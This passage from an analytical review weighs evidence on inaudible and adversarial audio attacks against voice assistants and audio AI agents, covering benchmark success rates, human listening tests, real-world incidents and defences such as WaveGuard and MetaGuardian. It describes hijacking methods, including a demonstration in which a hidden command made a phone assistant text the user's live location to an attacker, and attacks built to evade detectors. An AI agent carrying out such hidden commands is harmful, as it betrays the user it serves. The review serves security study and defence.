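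Average success directly in front of the device was 20 points higher than the benchmark's 49%, even though playback usually weakens an attack. The paper does not explain the difference. The two tests may have used different models, so comparing their figures can't establish how much less effective the attacks are when played in a room than when supplied as audio files.

In the most concrete demonstration, the attacker sent a hidden command while a user was asking the Doubao phone for the weather and a travel route. The assistant opened a map app, started sharing the user's live location and texted the link to the attacker. Each step used an ordinary function of the phone, unlike some of the actions in the sandbox. The researchers describe this as a case study and give no success rate. The demonstration took place in a noisy office according to the paper's text but a quiet one according to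 its illustration, so the conditions are unclear.

Liu and colleagues describe their figures as realistic lower bounds, which is too strong for the angle test, where the attacker was within arm's reach of the device, and for a sandbox with unusually dangerous tools. The phone experiments support the narrower conclusion that a commercially available assistant carried out a stranger's inaudible commands while its owner was speaking to it. The team told Doubao's developers about the attacks before publication.

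### Are more capable models easier to hijack?

Liu and colleagues suggest that the better acoustic encoders of advanced models make them more sensitive to hidden commands. Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model, and the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the least. But a model that often fails to carry out its user's requests will also fail to carry out an attacker's. The benchmark offers a way to check this, because the researchers measured how often each model completed the user's request when there was no attack:

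| Model | User's request, no attack | Attack success | Attack success ÷ no-attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.5% | 45% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 0.74 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 87.5% | 53% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 83% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 60% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82% | 56% | 0.68 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 79.5% | 56% | 0.71 |
| MiMo-Audio | 66.5% | 44% | 0.67 |
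| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 51% | 0.77 |
| MiniCPM-o | 61.5% | 33% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42% | 27% | 0.64 |

The first two columns have a correlation of 0.79, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, but two weak models account for much of it. Removing Flash-Lite lowers the correlation to 0.63, and removing MiniCPM-o as well lowers it to 0.41, which is weak evidence of a link in a sample of nine models.

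The ratio in the last column roughly adjusts for general ability, and its correlation with success on ordinary requests is close to zero. Flash-Lite, apparently the safest model, has a higher ratio than GPT-4o Audio. Attacks on it probably succeed less often because it completes few requests of any kind. Liu and colleagues caution that a low attack success rate can be a sign of limited ability.

Qwen3-Omni-Flash is the clearest exception to their suggestion. It completed slightly more ordinary requests than Gemini 3 Pro, but attacks on it succeeded 24 percentage points less often. Developers can evidently build a capable model that is less vulnerable to these attacks, though the benchmark does not show how.

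The results on distorted commands come closer than the others to measuring hearing alone, though completing a request also requires understanding it and choosing the right tool. Gemini 3 Pro followed 66% of the commands with a scrambled spectrum, while Qwen3-Omni-Flash followed 27%. The gap was much smaller on the ultrasonic-carrier samples, at 92% and 82%, where both models evidently had less trouble recovering the words. Gemini 3 Pro may be more vulnerable partly because it can make out speech that other models can't. This fits what the researchers propose, but comparing two models can't establish a general rule.

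### Results for newer models

The AudioAgentSecurity figures are for Gemini 3 Pro and other models current in 2025 or early 2026, and the AudioHijack figures are for small open models and three services built on such models. Developers have since released more capable systems, on which the attacks may succeed more or less often.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) tested two later models, GPT-Audio mini and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, with the same malicious instructions as text and as ordinary synthetic speech. GPT-Audio mini followed 27.3% of the written instructions but only 1.3% of the spoken ones. For Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, the rate fell from 50.5% for text to 15.8% for speech. The service rejected 56 of the written samples before they reached Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, which complicates the comparison. Both models still completed more than 90% of users' tasks when the malicious instructions were spoken.

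These models received the user's instructions as text and only the untrusted material as sound, so they could in principle use that difference to tell the two apart. In AudioAgentSecurity, both arrived in a single recording. The attacks on these models also used undisguised spoken instructions, whereas AudioHijack's changes to the audio contain no spoken instruction for a model to recognise and reject. The low rates are encouraging for agents that take typed requests about audio files, but they are much weaker evidence about agents that take requests by voice.

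## Listening tests: what people notice

Only a listening test can establish that people cannot perceive a signal. In the published tests, almost nobody made out a command hidden in speech or music, but many listeners noticed that the recording sounded wrong. Signals near or beyond the limits of hearing were much harder to notice, though some of those tests could have missed a real effect.

### Five ways to ask

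The tests differ in what they ask, and each question suits a different claim:

| Design | What the listener does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Oddity question | Hears one recording and says whether anything sounds wrong | Whether the change escapes someone listening for it |
| Transcription | Writes down the words | Whether the command is unintelligible |
| Same or different | Hears two recordings and says whether they are identical | Whether the change is inaudible |
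| ABX test | Hears A and B, then says which of them X is | Whether the change is inaudible |
| Quality rating | Scores or ranks recordings | How conspicuous the change is |

In an ABX test, guessing gives 50%, so a reliably higher score shows that some listeners heard a difference, even if they didn't feel sure of it. In a simpler version, listeners hear the original and the altered recording and say which is the original, so guessing again gives 50%.

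Guessing has no fixed score when listeners are asked whether a recording sounds odd or whether two recordings are the same. People report noise in clean recordings and hear differences between two copies of the same file, so researchers need to include unaltered recordings for comparison. Transcription is a poor measure of whether people can hear an attack, because a listener who hears loud static every time but writes down no words still counts as a success for the attacker.

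None of these designs fully tests whether a signal goes unnoticed, because asking the question prompts people to pay attention. A full test would need listeners who are busy with something else, like the people following a conversation in the gorilla experiment.

### Changes hidden under speech

Qin and colleagues asked 80 online workers to wear headphones and listen to their masked recordings. Each worker answered one kind of question about 20 recordings or pairs of recordings and could replay them. When workers heard one recording at a time, they reported noise in 23% of the masked recordings and 19% of the unaltered ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They reported noise in 66% of recordings made by Carlini and Wagner's method, which limits only the peak loudness of the change.

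Masking worked much less well for recordings that were also designed to withstand room echo. The workers heard noise in 83% of these, compared with 6% of the unaltered recordings. The researchers think the figure for unaltered recordings fell from 19% to 6% because clean sound is easier to recognise among obviously noisy examples.

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, put similar questions to 25 colleagues and friends. These listeners rated 36% of masked recordings clean, compared with 82% of originals. They rated only 6% clean when the researchers had also prepared the masked recordings for playback in a room. In the main playback test, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, none of those specially prepared recordings ever produced its full target phrase.

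The table shows how often listeners in both studies detected something, with "prepared" meaning prepared for room echo:

| Answer | Qin, masked | Qin, masked and prepared | Ettenhofer, masked | Ettenhofer, masked and prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recording has noise or other faults | 19% | 6% | 18% | 18% |
| Altered recording has noise or other faults | 23% | 83% | 64% | 94% |
| Two identical recordings are different | 15% | – | 10% | 10% |
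| Original and altered recording are different | 24% | 71% | 56% | 100% |
| Correctly picks the original from a pair | 66% | 89% | 80% | 86% |

The studies disagree most about masked recordings that were not prepared for playback in a room. They attacked different recognisers, and one recogniser may have required a more conspicuous change to the audio. Qin and colleagues asked listeners about background noise, while Ettenhofer and colleagues invited suspicion by asking about unusual noise, artifacts or manipulations. Ettenhofer and colleagues' listeners also heard the masked recordings alongside cruder attacks. Each percentage they report for a single recording is based on only 50 answers.

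The choice of question matters even for the same recordings. Suppose that a listener either detects the change or answers as if there were none, guessing where necessary. The workers in the study by Qin and colleagues then detected the masked changes this often:

Noise in one recording: (23 − 19) ÷ (100 − 19) ≈ 5%

Same or different: (24 − 15) ÷ (100 − 15) ≈ 11%

Picking the original: 2 × 66 − 100 = 32%

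A study that asked only about noise would have missed most of what people could detect. For the masked recordings of Ettenhofer and colleagues, the same calculation gives between 51% and 60% for all three questions, so those changes were easy to notice whichever question the researchers asked. Qin and colleagues consider the noise question the most realistic of their tests, and it is the closest to the situation of a user who receives only the altered file.

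The listening results also show that signal-to-noise ratio can be a very poor guide to what people notice. Ettenhofer and colleagues compared their masked recordings with unmasked ones, in which they limited only the overall size of the change. The changes averaged 7 dB below the speech in the masked recordings and 23 dB below it in the unmasked ones, so the masked changes had nearly 40 times as much power relative to the speech. Yet listeners called 36% of the masked recordings clean, compared with only 14% of the unmasked ones. When they ranked four versions of a recording from best (1) to worst (4), the masked version averaged 1.18 and the unmasked version 2.58.

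This weakens the case that AudioHijack is imperceptible. That case rests on computed comparisons with a copy that has added echo, not on tests with human listeners. People who heard only the altered recording might accept the echo as the sound of an ordinary room, but an ABX test against the true original would be much harder to pass.

### Hearing noise but not words

The songs that Yakura and Sakuma altered had to work through a loudspeaker, so the changes were loud. They ran a separate online survey for each of six clips, with 25 listeners per clip. The listeners heard the clip three times and answered a more revealing question each time.

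The listeners first said whether they had heard anything abnormal. Between 32% and 56% had, depending on the clip, and they compared the sound to a bad phone connection, heavy compression or birds in the background. The researchers then told them that the clip contained a voice and asked for the words, but nobody heard the target phrase. Finally, the listeners saw eight phrases and tried to pick the right one. Between 0% and 8% succeeded, and most said they weren't sure.

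Over all six clips, listeners chose a phrase 46 times and were right six times (13%), close to the one in eight expected from guessing. The hidden phrases were therefore unintelligible in this test, even to people who knew what to listen for.

Yakura and Sakuma call the clips almost unnoticeable, although about half of the listeners heard something abnormal in some of them. The survey included no unaltered music for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of this was due to the attack. Still, people who hear a sound and blame a poor connection don't suspect a command, which may be all the attacker needs.

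*CommanderSong* reported similar results. According to Yakura and Sakuma, about 65% of its listeners noticed abnormal noise, but only 2.2% realised that the lyrics had changed.

In speech, the original sentence seems to hide the new one just as well. Ettenhofer and colleagues asked 25 listeners to transcribe one recording each and note any words in the background. All of them transcribed the original sentence correctly, and 22 heard no other words. Of the other three, only one identified part of the hidden command. That person heard the word "please" from "Please open the door", in a recording made without masking.

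### Do people understand more than they can write down?

Lepori and Firestone (2020) argue in *Can you hear me now?* that transcription tests underestimate what people understand. A person may perceive something without being able to describe it. For example, some people with damage to the visual parts of the brain can't say which way a line is pointing, but answer correctly when asked whether it is horizontal or vertical. Listeners may also report only what they are confident about, or leave out details they think the researchers don't want.

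Partial understanding can be enough to protect someone. A phone owner who hears mostly nonsense but catches "9-1-1" may guess what the phone is about to do. Someone who recognises the noise as speech but can't make out any words might still switch the device off.

Lepori and Firestone tested this on the noise-like commands from *Hidden Voice Commands*. That paper had reported that nobody understood the commands made with white-box access, and that listeners "believed our audio was not speech". Lepori and Firestone made new recordings with the same method. They chose the version that doesn't adjust for playback in a room, because they wanted the words to be as hard to understand as possible.

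They recruited 100 online participants for each of five experiments and fixed the hypotheses and analyses in advance. An average of 77% passed checks on their attention and audio equipment, though the results remained statistically significant with everyone included. Guessing would give 50% in every experiment:

| Experiment | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Say which of two recordings contains speech | 70.6% |
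| 2 | Say whether one recording contains speech | 62.2% |
| 3 | Choose the missing last word of a phrase | 67.6% |
| 4 | The same, with the choices shown only after the recording | 67.8% |
| 5 | Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% |

In the first experiment, participants heard the same distorted phrase played forwards and backwards. The two versions have the same length, loudness and mix of pitches, so participants had to recognise patterns typical of speech. About 93% of them were right more often than wrong. A repeat of the experiment gave a lower score, 63.8%. In the second experiment, participants could not compare two versions, which is closer to hearing a strange noise at home.

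People can recognise a sound as speech without understanding it, so the third experiment tested whether participants understood the words. They heard a phrase such as "It is no use crying over spilled" and chose between "milk" and the ending of a different phrase. Knowing the choices might have helped them decode the recording, so the fourth experiment revealed the choices only after the recording had finished. Participants who played the recording only once still chose correctly 69.8% of the time.

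One recognisable word, such as "crying", could suggest the right ending. The fifth experiment therefore used sums such as "six minus two", where mishearing one word usually leads to a wrong answer. Someone who heard only "minus" could still do better than chance by choosing the smaller number. But on the sums where this strategy would fail, participants got 67.8% right, so the strategy doesn't explain the result.

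The experiments refute the claim that nobody understands these commands, but they also show that understanding is limited. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 64.6% means they knew it for about 29% of the sums. The researchers had also told them that a robot had hidden messages in the recordings. For the missing-word experiments, the researchers used the 20 phrases that participants in the second experiment had classified most accurately.

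A phone's owner has no such warning and no pair of answers to choose from. But real commands also use a small vocabulary, as Lepori and Firestone point out, and a person who knows that phones respond to words like "call" and "unlock" may find the commands easier to pick out.

Lepori and Firestone don't extend their result to every attack. They accept that people can't understand ultrasonic commands, and they expect commands embedded in normal speech to be particularly hard to decipher. The eight-phrase question in Yakura and Sakuma's survey supports that distinction, since a list of possible answers didn't help people find commands hidden in music. However, listeners answered that they weren't sure 104 times out of 150, and a test that required a choice might have revealed some understanding. Lepori and Firestone's objection is strongest for distorted speech, which still contains some of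 the cues that people use to recognise words.

### What a null result can hide

The strongest listening result for an attacker comes from *Sirens' Whisper*, which used near-ultrasound. Ling and colleagues seated 32 people aged 21 to 63 about 1 m from a loudspeaker and gave them an ABX test. One reference recording contained only background sound, and the other contained the same background with the attack mixed in. These are the shares of correct answers for each background:

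| Quiet | Office | Restaurant | Park | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.1% | 47.5% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.2% |

None of these scores differs significantly from 50%. The participants also compared the two recordings directly on a scale where 5 meant indistinguishable, and the average rating was at least 4.92 for every background.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. Suppose an ABX test has 200 trials and people answer exactly half correctly. The uncertainty in that score is:

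standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

95% range = 50% ± 1.96 × 3.5 ≈ 43% to 57%

If people hear the signal in some trials and guess in the rest, a true accuracy of 57% means they hear it in 14% of trials, or about one in seven. An attack that one person in seven could hear would be risky in a crowded office.

The paper doesn't state how many trials each background had, but its p-values are consistent with 192, or six per person. If four of the 32 people heard the signal every time and the rest guessed, the expected average would be only about 56%, which usually isn't statistically significant with that many trials. The average is especially likely to obscure such a group here because the signal starts at 17 kHz, where young adults hear much better than older ones. Separate scores for the youngest participants would make such a group easier to detect.

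Combining the five backgrounds gives stronger evidence. The average score is 49.9%, and 960 trials would narrow the range to about 47–53%. At 53%, listeners would hear the signal in about 6% of trials, equivalent to two of the 32 people hearing it every time. But the combined score mixes a quiet background with noisy ones that might mask the signal, so it is weaker evidence about a quiet room.

The signal's level is also uncertain. The researchers set playback to about 70 dB at the listener's seat and adjusted all recordings to a consistent loudness. Near-ultrasound mixed into a background at that level may be weaker than the same signal played alone at 70 dB, especially when the background is loud.

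### The playback equipment

A listening test can also miss an effect if the equipment doesn't reproduce the signal. In the study of sound between 5 and 20 Hz, 112 student volunteers rated the noise in each recording from 1 (completely imperceptible) to 7 (highly noticeable). The low-frequency attack averaged 1.33, compared with 1.17 for clean recordings. Two other attacks, adjusted to the same overall power, averaged 3.75 and 3.92.

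Zhang and colleagues played these recordings through ordinary headphones or loudspeakers, which may have reproduced so little of the attack that the volunteers heard hardly more than the original recording. The ratings show that someone who plays the altered file on everyday equipment is unlikely to notice anything, but not what a person would hear or feel near a source powerful enough to carry out the attack through the air.

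Ordinary headphones make changes within the speech band easier to hear because they reduce room noise that might mask faint sounds. Qin and colleagues asked all their listeners to use headphones, and 64% of listeners in the survey by Ettenhofer and colleagues did so. Nearly everyone in that survey was also in a quiet place. Many users hear a recording through a phone speaker in a noisier room and would probably notice less.

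### Who is listening, and for what

Age matters most for near-ultrasound and for the faint sounds that can leak from ultrasonic equipment. Ning and colleagues included children as young as eight in their leakage test, but most studies recruited only adults. More than 90% of the listeners who answered Ettenhofer and colleagues were between 21 and 40, and Qin and colleagues didn't record ages at all. Age matters less for changes hidden under speech, which mostly lie at frequencies that older people can still hear.

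Attention probably makes a bigger difference. In nearly all of these tests, people knew to listen for something. Many could replay the sound, and some improved with practice. Qin and colleagues found that workers were about 3% better at detecting altered recordings in the second half of the test than in the first. If listeners like these miss a signal, a busy user with the same equipment and no better hearing would almost certainly miss it too, provided the test was large enough. But a busy user may also miss a signal that warned listeners notice.

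Liu and colleagues came closest to testing busy users. They recruited 20 volunteers from their laboratory, ten men and ten women aged 20 to 40, all of whom had passed a hearing test. Each volunteer asked a Doubao phone to check the weather and plan a route while the researchers played hidden commands. Neither the volunteers nor the people running the sessions knew when an attack would come or what form it would take. Each volunteer completed ten trials with each of three groups of attacks, giving 600 judgements from indoor and outdoor sessions.

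The researchers recorded separately whether people noticed an unusual sound and whether they understood it. People rarely noticed or understood ultrasonic and other high-frequency commands. Distorted commands were designed to be hard to understand, but people often noticed their sudden noises. People also often noticed a voice in foreign-language, dialect and altered-speed commands without understanding what the command was.

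This test is better than the others at distinguishing a command people don't notice from one they notice but can't understand. But all 600 judgements came from trials with an attack, so the study didn't measure how often the volunteers would have reported a strange sound when nothing was hidden. The volunteers also worked in the laboratory that ran the study and heard 30 attacks each, so they would soon have learned to expect them. Someone hearing an audible command for the first time, while waiting for a weather report, might well notice less.

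## What has been seen outside the laboratory

A news search in December 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone being harmed by inaudible commands. This narrow search used a single query and covered only one database of incidents or software flaws, an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

The computer scientist Doug Szajda, in an undated University of Richmond article, describes attempts to trick commercial voice systems as still mainly proofs of concept. Kingsley (2026), in the newsletter *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?*, identifies advertising as the documented real-world use of hidden sound and reports that the Light Commands researchers had seen no sign of anyone using their laser attack maliciously. Kingsley doubts this but gives no counterexample.

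### A demonstration filed as an incident

A May 2026 entry in the OECD's monitor, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants*, covers a demonstration by researchers from China and Singapore, and its description matches AudioHijack. The entry looks like a real case because it is labeled "AI Incident", on the grounds that the event caused direct harm. The explanation for the label, written by an AI system, describes the harm as "realized or highly plausible" without specifying which. The OECD warns readers not to treat the entry as its official view.

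Chen and colleagues worked in isolated environments, used no personal data and replaced attacker addresses with placeholders, so their experiments had no victims. The entry also mentions smart speakers, which the researchers did not test. Anyone who counts attacks from a database like this needs to check whether each entry describes an actual victim.

### Commands from the television

Audible commands have set off devices in people's homes, usually by accident. In a Microsoft television advertisement from June 2014, an actor gave a voice command to an Xbox games console, and viewers' consoles carried it out. In January 2017, a news presenter repeated the words a child had used to order a dollhouse through Amazon's Alexa, and viewers' Alexa devices tried to order dollhouses too.

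In April 2017, Burger King deliberately triggered Google's assistant with a television advertisement. An actor in the advertisement woke the assistant and asked about a hamburger, and Google Home speakers near the television began reading out the Wikipedia article about it. Within hours, Google stopped its speakers from responding to that recording, but they still couldn't distinguish a viewer's voice from a voice on television.

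The devices acted on the commands because nothing between the microphone and the action depended on who was speaking. A wake-word detector responds to a pattern of sound. The recogniser then passes on text, which contains no trace of the speaker's voice or of the loudspeaker that played it. Devices of the same make usually respond to the same phrase, so one broadcast can trigger many of them. Checking for the owner's voice would help only somewhat, since Siri's check accepted many other voices in 2017.

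These broadcasts were easy to notice because viewers heard both the command and their own speaker's response. If a hidden command triggered a silent action, they would hear neither.

### Beacons that track phones

Advertisers have sent near-ultrasonic signals to phones on a commercial scale. A shop or television programme plays a beacon, a pattern of tones between 18 and 20 kHz that identifies the shop or programme. In the simplest scheme, one tone stands for 0 and another for 1. An app that picks up the pattern can report that the phone's owner has entered the shop or is watching the programme.

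A beacon's frequencies are low enough for a phone to record directly, so it doesn't rely on distortion in the microphone. It works only with an app written to look for those tones. Voice assistants normally have no such code, and many speech models take in nothing above 8 kHz, so a beacon would have no effect on them.

In March 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission's staff sent warning letters to 12 developers whose Android apps appeared to contain beacon-detecting code from a company called SilverPush. According to the FTC (2016), the code could log what people watched on television while their phone was on. The apps asked for microphone access with no apparent need for it and did not tell users about the logging. SilverPush had said publicly that its service was not in use in the United States, so the staff warned developers about what their apps could do and did not accuse them of having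 tracked American viewers.

For *Privacy Threats through Ultrasonic Side Channels on Mobile Devices* (2017), Arp, Quiring and colleagues searched for both the apps and the beacons. Six apps with the SilverPush code were known in April 2015. The researchers found 39 more in a collection of about 1.3 million apps from December 2015, and the total had reached 234 by the time they published. These counts come from different searches, so more thorough searching may explain part of the increase. ITPro's *Alexa* reports between 2.25 million and 11.1 million downloads for a sample of five of the apps, none of which disclosed that it could listen for beacons.

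The beacons themselves were much harder to find. Arp and colleagues analysed more than 140 hours of audio and visited 35 stores in two European cities. They detected beacons in four of the stores and in some web media. They found none in television streams from seven countries, although phones with these apps were ready to receive them. SilverPush later said it had stopped using the technology.

The beacons show that ordinary phones can pick up inaudible data and that many people will install software that listens for it, but not that a phone would obey a command sent the same way.

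Arp and colleagues also found that common audio compression damages beacons enough that anyone is unlikely to be able to distribute them through popular streaming sites. Compression could also affect NUIT, the near-ultrasonic attack of 2023, which can be delivered through a YouTube video, according to a news release from the University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA). But the two studies are six years apart and used different signals, so the finding for beacons may not apply to NUIT.

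### What companies did when researchers told them

The best-documented response concerns text that a voice assistant did not read aloud. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, reported that a message could hijack Google's Gemini through an Android notification, a flaw found by the security company SafeBreach. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (2026), describes a version aimed at people who use Gemini by voice. The attacker hides a question inside a link. Gemini reads the message aloud but skips the link, so the user hears something harmless, says yes, and unknowingly approves the hidden request.

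SafeBreach reported the flaw to Google in August 2025. Google reduced the risk in mid-November by improving the classifier that screens content, and the flaw became public in June 2026. Screening for written instructions would be less useful against AudioHijack, because its altered recordings contain no written or spoken instructions.

Less is public about the audio attacks of 2026. CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* reports that Chen and colleagues sent Microsoft and Mistral examples of working attacks, and that Microsoft acknowledged the findings. That acknowledgment doesn't mean the flaw has been fixed, and a fix to the hosted services would not reach the copies of these open models that people have already downloaded. Liu and colleagues gave technical details to the teams behind Doubao and Qwen, but don't claim that either team has confirmed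 or fixed the problem.

Chen and colleagues released their code and data, while Liu and colleagues say they remove ready-made attack scripts and deployment settings from the material they release. Published code lets defenders test their own systems, but it also saves attackers a good deal of work.

Researchers inferred from their own failed tests that Apple had changed Siri in 2019. Neither that change nor Google's block on the Burger King advertisement is evidence that Apple, Google or Amazon acted against ultrasonic commands. The iPhone 14 Pro, which went on sale five years after *DolphinAttack*, still obeyed such commands.

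### Why there are no known cases

The absence of cases is informative only if attacks tend to come to light. Suppose that each attack has a probability p of leading to a confirmed public report, independently of the others. Then:

probability of no report after n attacks = (1 − p)ⁿ

If one attack in 100 came to light, 300 attacks would have a 95% chance of producing at least one report. If only one in 1,000 did, the same chance would require about 3,000 attacks. Nobody has measured the share of attacks that come to light, and it could be very low when victims can't hear the sound. A narrow search could also have missed an existing report.

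The lack of reports is fairly good evidence against large campaigns with visible effects. Szajda imagines elevator music that makes people's phones dial an expensive number. If that happened to thousands of people, the charges would appear on their bills, and some of them would complain. An attack on one chosen person could much more easily stay hidden.

Reports of real attacks are probably scarce partly because the attacks are difficult. Ultrasonic attacks usually need special equipment near the victim, and AudioHijack needs access to the target model or a closely related one. Attackers also had less to gain in 2017, when an assistant could open an app or place a call, than they do now from an agent that can read a calendar and send email.

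Criminals also have easier methods. One of NUIT's designers told UTSA that hackers most often use social engineering, such as tricking people into installing a malicious app. A case from Microsoft suggests that criminals prefer familiar goals even when they borrow a technique from AI research. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes invisible text characters that had become popular for hiding instructions to AI models. Phishers were using them in emails aimed at ordinary people, to break up words such as "funding" so that email filters would not recognise the words.

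That case also shows how much easier attacks are to detect in email than in sound. Microsoft could check messages against a signature and count the matches, but nobody has a comparable view of the sound that reaches phones and speakers. The matches rose from about 21,000 on February 8 to more than 1.3 million the next day, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026).

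Some victims may have noticed the result of an attack and blamed something else. Voice assistants often wake by mistake, so an owner who finds a strange message or purchase might assume the device misheard a conversation. Someone whose agent emailed a stranger might suspect a stolen password before suspecting a recording they had asked the agent to summarise. The location-sharing attack on the Doubao phone used only ordinary functions, so a victim would have little reason to suspect a sound.

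Attacks on real victims are probably rare, because they take more effort than phishing and have offered little extra reward. But the evidence is too weak to rule out attacks on individuals. Attacks could become more common as agents gain access to more accounts and attackers obtain published code.

Companies that store the audio sent to their models could provide better evidence. Microsoft and Mistral have examples of the attack and could search a random sample of past requests for anything similar. If they found nothing in a million recordings, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million past requests contained an attack their search could recognise. Finding attacks on customers who had never complained would show that victims do not notice them.

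Attackers may prefer easier methods. To find out, investigators would need to know how the instruction reached the agent in each confirmed hijacking, which requires the original audio and a log linking every action to the input that prompted it. If most hijackings began with an email or a web page, that would be evidence of the preference.

Researchers could also survey public audio, as Arp and colleagues did for beacons. Their detector picks up unusual energy above 18 kHz, so it could flag a near-ultrasonic command in a video or a shop. It would miss AudioHijack, which alters sound within the audible frequency range. It would also miss true ultrasound played near a device, unless someone there was recording with equipment that could capture it.

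## Trials of automatic defences

Automatic defences can act at any point between the microphone and the agent's reply. Most stopped most attacks in their designers' own trials, but the attackers often did not know about the defence. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier detector that transcribed the first part of a recording separately and compared the result with the full transcript. It seemed to work well until other researchers designed an attack specifically to evade it, which succeeded every time. A trial against attackers who know about the defence is therefore much better evidence that it works than a high success rate against older attacks.

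### At the microphone

The most direct defence against ultrasonic commands is a microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues proposed this in *DolphinAttack* (2017), noting that the iPhone 6 Plus already resisted their commands well. For existing microphones, they proposed adding a circuit before the low-pass filter, where the signal still contains both the ultrasound and the voice command recovered from it. The circuit could detect the match and cancel the command. Real speech has no matching ultrasound, so the circuit would leave it alone. Both defences would require manufacturers to change the hardware.

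Later designs use several microphones or loudspeakers. Ning and colleagues describe EarArray, which detects an ultrasonic command from small differences in when the sound reaches each of a device's microphones, and AIC, which uses an array of loudspeakers to interfere with the command. The reported success rates for both are above 90%. But AIC's loudspeakers are hard to carry, and EarArray has to switch the assistant off when it detects an attack.

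Detectors that look for telltale features in the recorded sound also depend on the microphone. Ning and colleagues recorded the same ultrasonic command 30 times on several devices and measured three features that an earlier detector relies on. The features differed between devices by 17%, 22% and 81%, enough for the command to pass as ordinary speech on an iPhone 14 Pro, a Xiaomi 14 and a Pixel 8 Pro. Outside developers can't easily fix this on smart speakers from Amazon, Apple, Xiaomi or Huawei because they can't access the audio.

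Ning and colleagues built MetaGuardian, a 3D-printed resin cover that fits over the microphone and needs no software or power. Its small cavities each absorb sound near one pitch. A single cavity covers a band only 1–2 kHz wide, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kHz would normally take about 13 of them. When the cavities are placed in a row 0.1 mm apart, they affect one another and each covers a band nearly four times as wide, so three are enough.

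In simulations, less than 15% of the ultrasound got through. The strength of the voice that forms in the microphone depends on the square of the sound pressure. If the 15% refers to pressure, at most about 2% of the voice would remain.

The cover also contains a coiled channel that amplifies sound between 2 and 4 kHz. Ning and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations often lie in this band, while speech recognition depends more on lower frequencies. The amplification therefore distorts the perturbations more than the user's words. The opaque resin also blocks lasers.

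The researchers tested nine phones and smart speakers, with 30 attempts per attack. The MetaGuardian cover blocked every attempt by three ultrasonic attacks at the longest ranges their designers had reported. This is a fairly easy test, since an attack at its longest range is barely strong enough to work. At half a metre, the cover still blocked more than 93% of attempts. It also blocked more than 97% of attempts by five attacks that use audible sound, played from 10 cm away. The devices recognised every ordinary command from synthetic voices and 20 volunteers. For the laser, the researchers measured only whether light passed through the cover, and none did.

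The cover's results against audible attacks are the least certain to last. It changes every sound in the same fixed way, much as a room does, and attackers have already learned to allow for room acoustics. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that the cover's fixed frequency bands make it ineffective against attacks that adapt. They also call the design bulky and warn that it may disable features that use ultrasound, such as gesture recognition. The cover does not stop a stranger from giving a command in a foreign language, because that is ordinary speech.

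The defence in SUAD, the study of attacks through tabletops, needs no new hardware because it uses the phone's loudspeaker, which continuously plays a faint adversarial perturbation on an 18 kHz carrier. On its own, this high-pitched noise has little effect on speech recognition. When an ultrasonic command arrives, the microphone's distortion mixes the two signals, and the perturbation garbles the command. Liu, Zhu and colleagues designed the perturbation to make a recogniser get more than 70% of a command's characters wrong, regardless of when the attack begins.

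The perturbation blocked over 98% of attempts by each of three ultrasonic attacks from 50 cm away, and users' ordinary wake phrases worked as well as before. But the attacks were also attempts to wake the assistant. An agent already in a conversation doesn't need waking, and the trial doesn't show whether the perturbation would stop a language model from understanding a longer instruction, since the model may be able to infer the missing words.

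The explanation for the result is also incomplete. Mixing the phone's 18 kHz signal with the attack's carrier produces interference at the difference between their frequencies. For an attack at 25 kHz, the interference is at about 7 kHz, near the top of the speech band. For an attack at 40 kHz, it is at about 22 kHz, where the filter removes it. Yet Liu, Zhu and colleagues report that the defence blocked over 98% of attacks at every carrier frequency they tried, and slightly more at higher frequencies. The defence may work partly in some other way. Young people may also hear the 18 kHz signal unless the phone plays it very quietly.

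### Comparing transcripts before and after distortion

Once the sound is in a recording, a defence can exploit the fragility of adversarial perturbations. WaveGuard transcribes a recording x, distorts it slightly to produce g(x), and transcribes it again. It flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much:

character difference between f(x) and f(g(x)) > chosen limit

A speech recogniser can still transcribe ordinary speech after mild distortion, but it usually no longer picks up hidden text. In one example, Hussain and colleagues used a recording altered so that the recogniser transcribed it as a command to open a malicious website. After mild distortion, the recogniser transcribed almost exactly what the speaker had said: "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about."

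The WaveGuard paper reports tests of five distortions on 100 recordings and altered versions of them, made with four attacks on DeepSpeech and Lingvo. The detector's area under the curve was between 0.91 and 1.00. This is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen altered recording a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. WaveGuard did worst on an untargeted attack, which aims only to make the transcript wrong and so has no particular phrase for the distortion to remove.

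The check adds little time. The slowest distortion took 0.8 seconds, while DeepSpeech took 2.5 seconds to transcribe a recording, and a computer can produce both transcripts at the same time.

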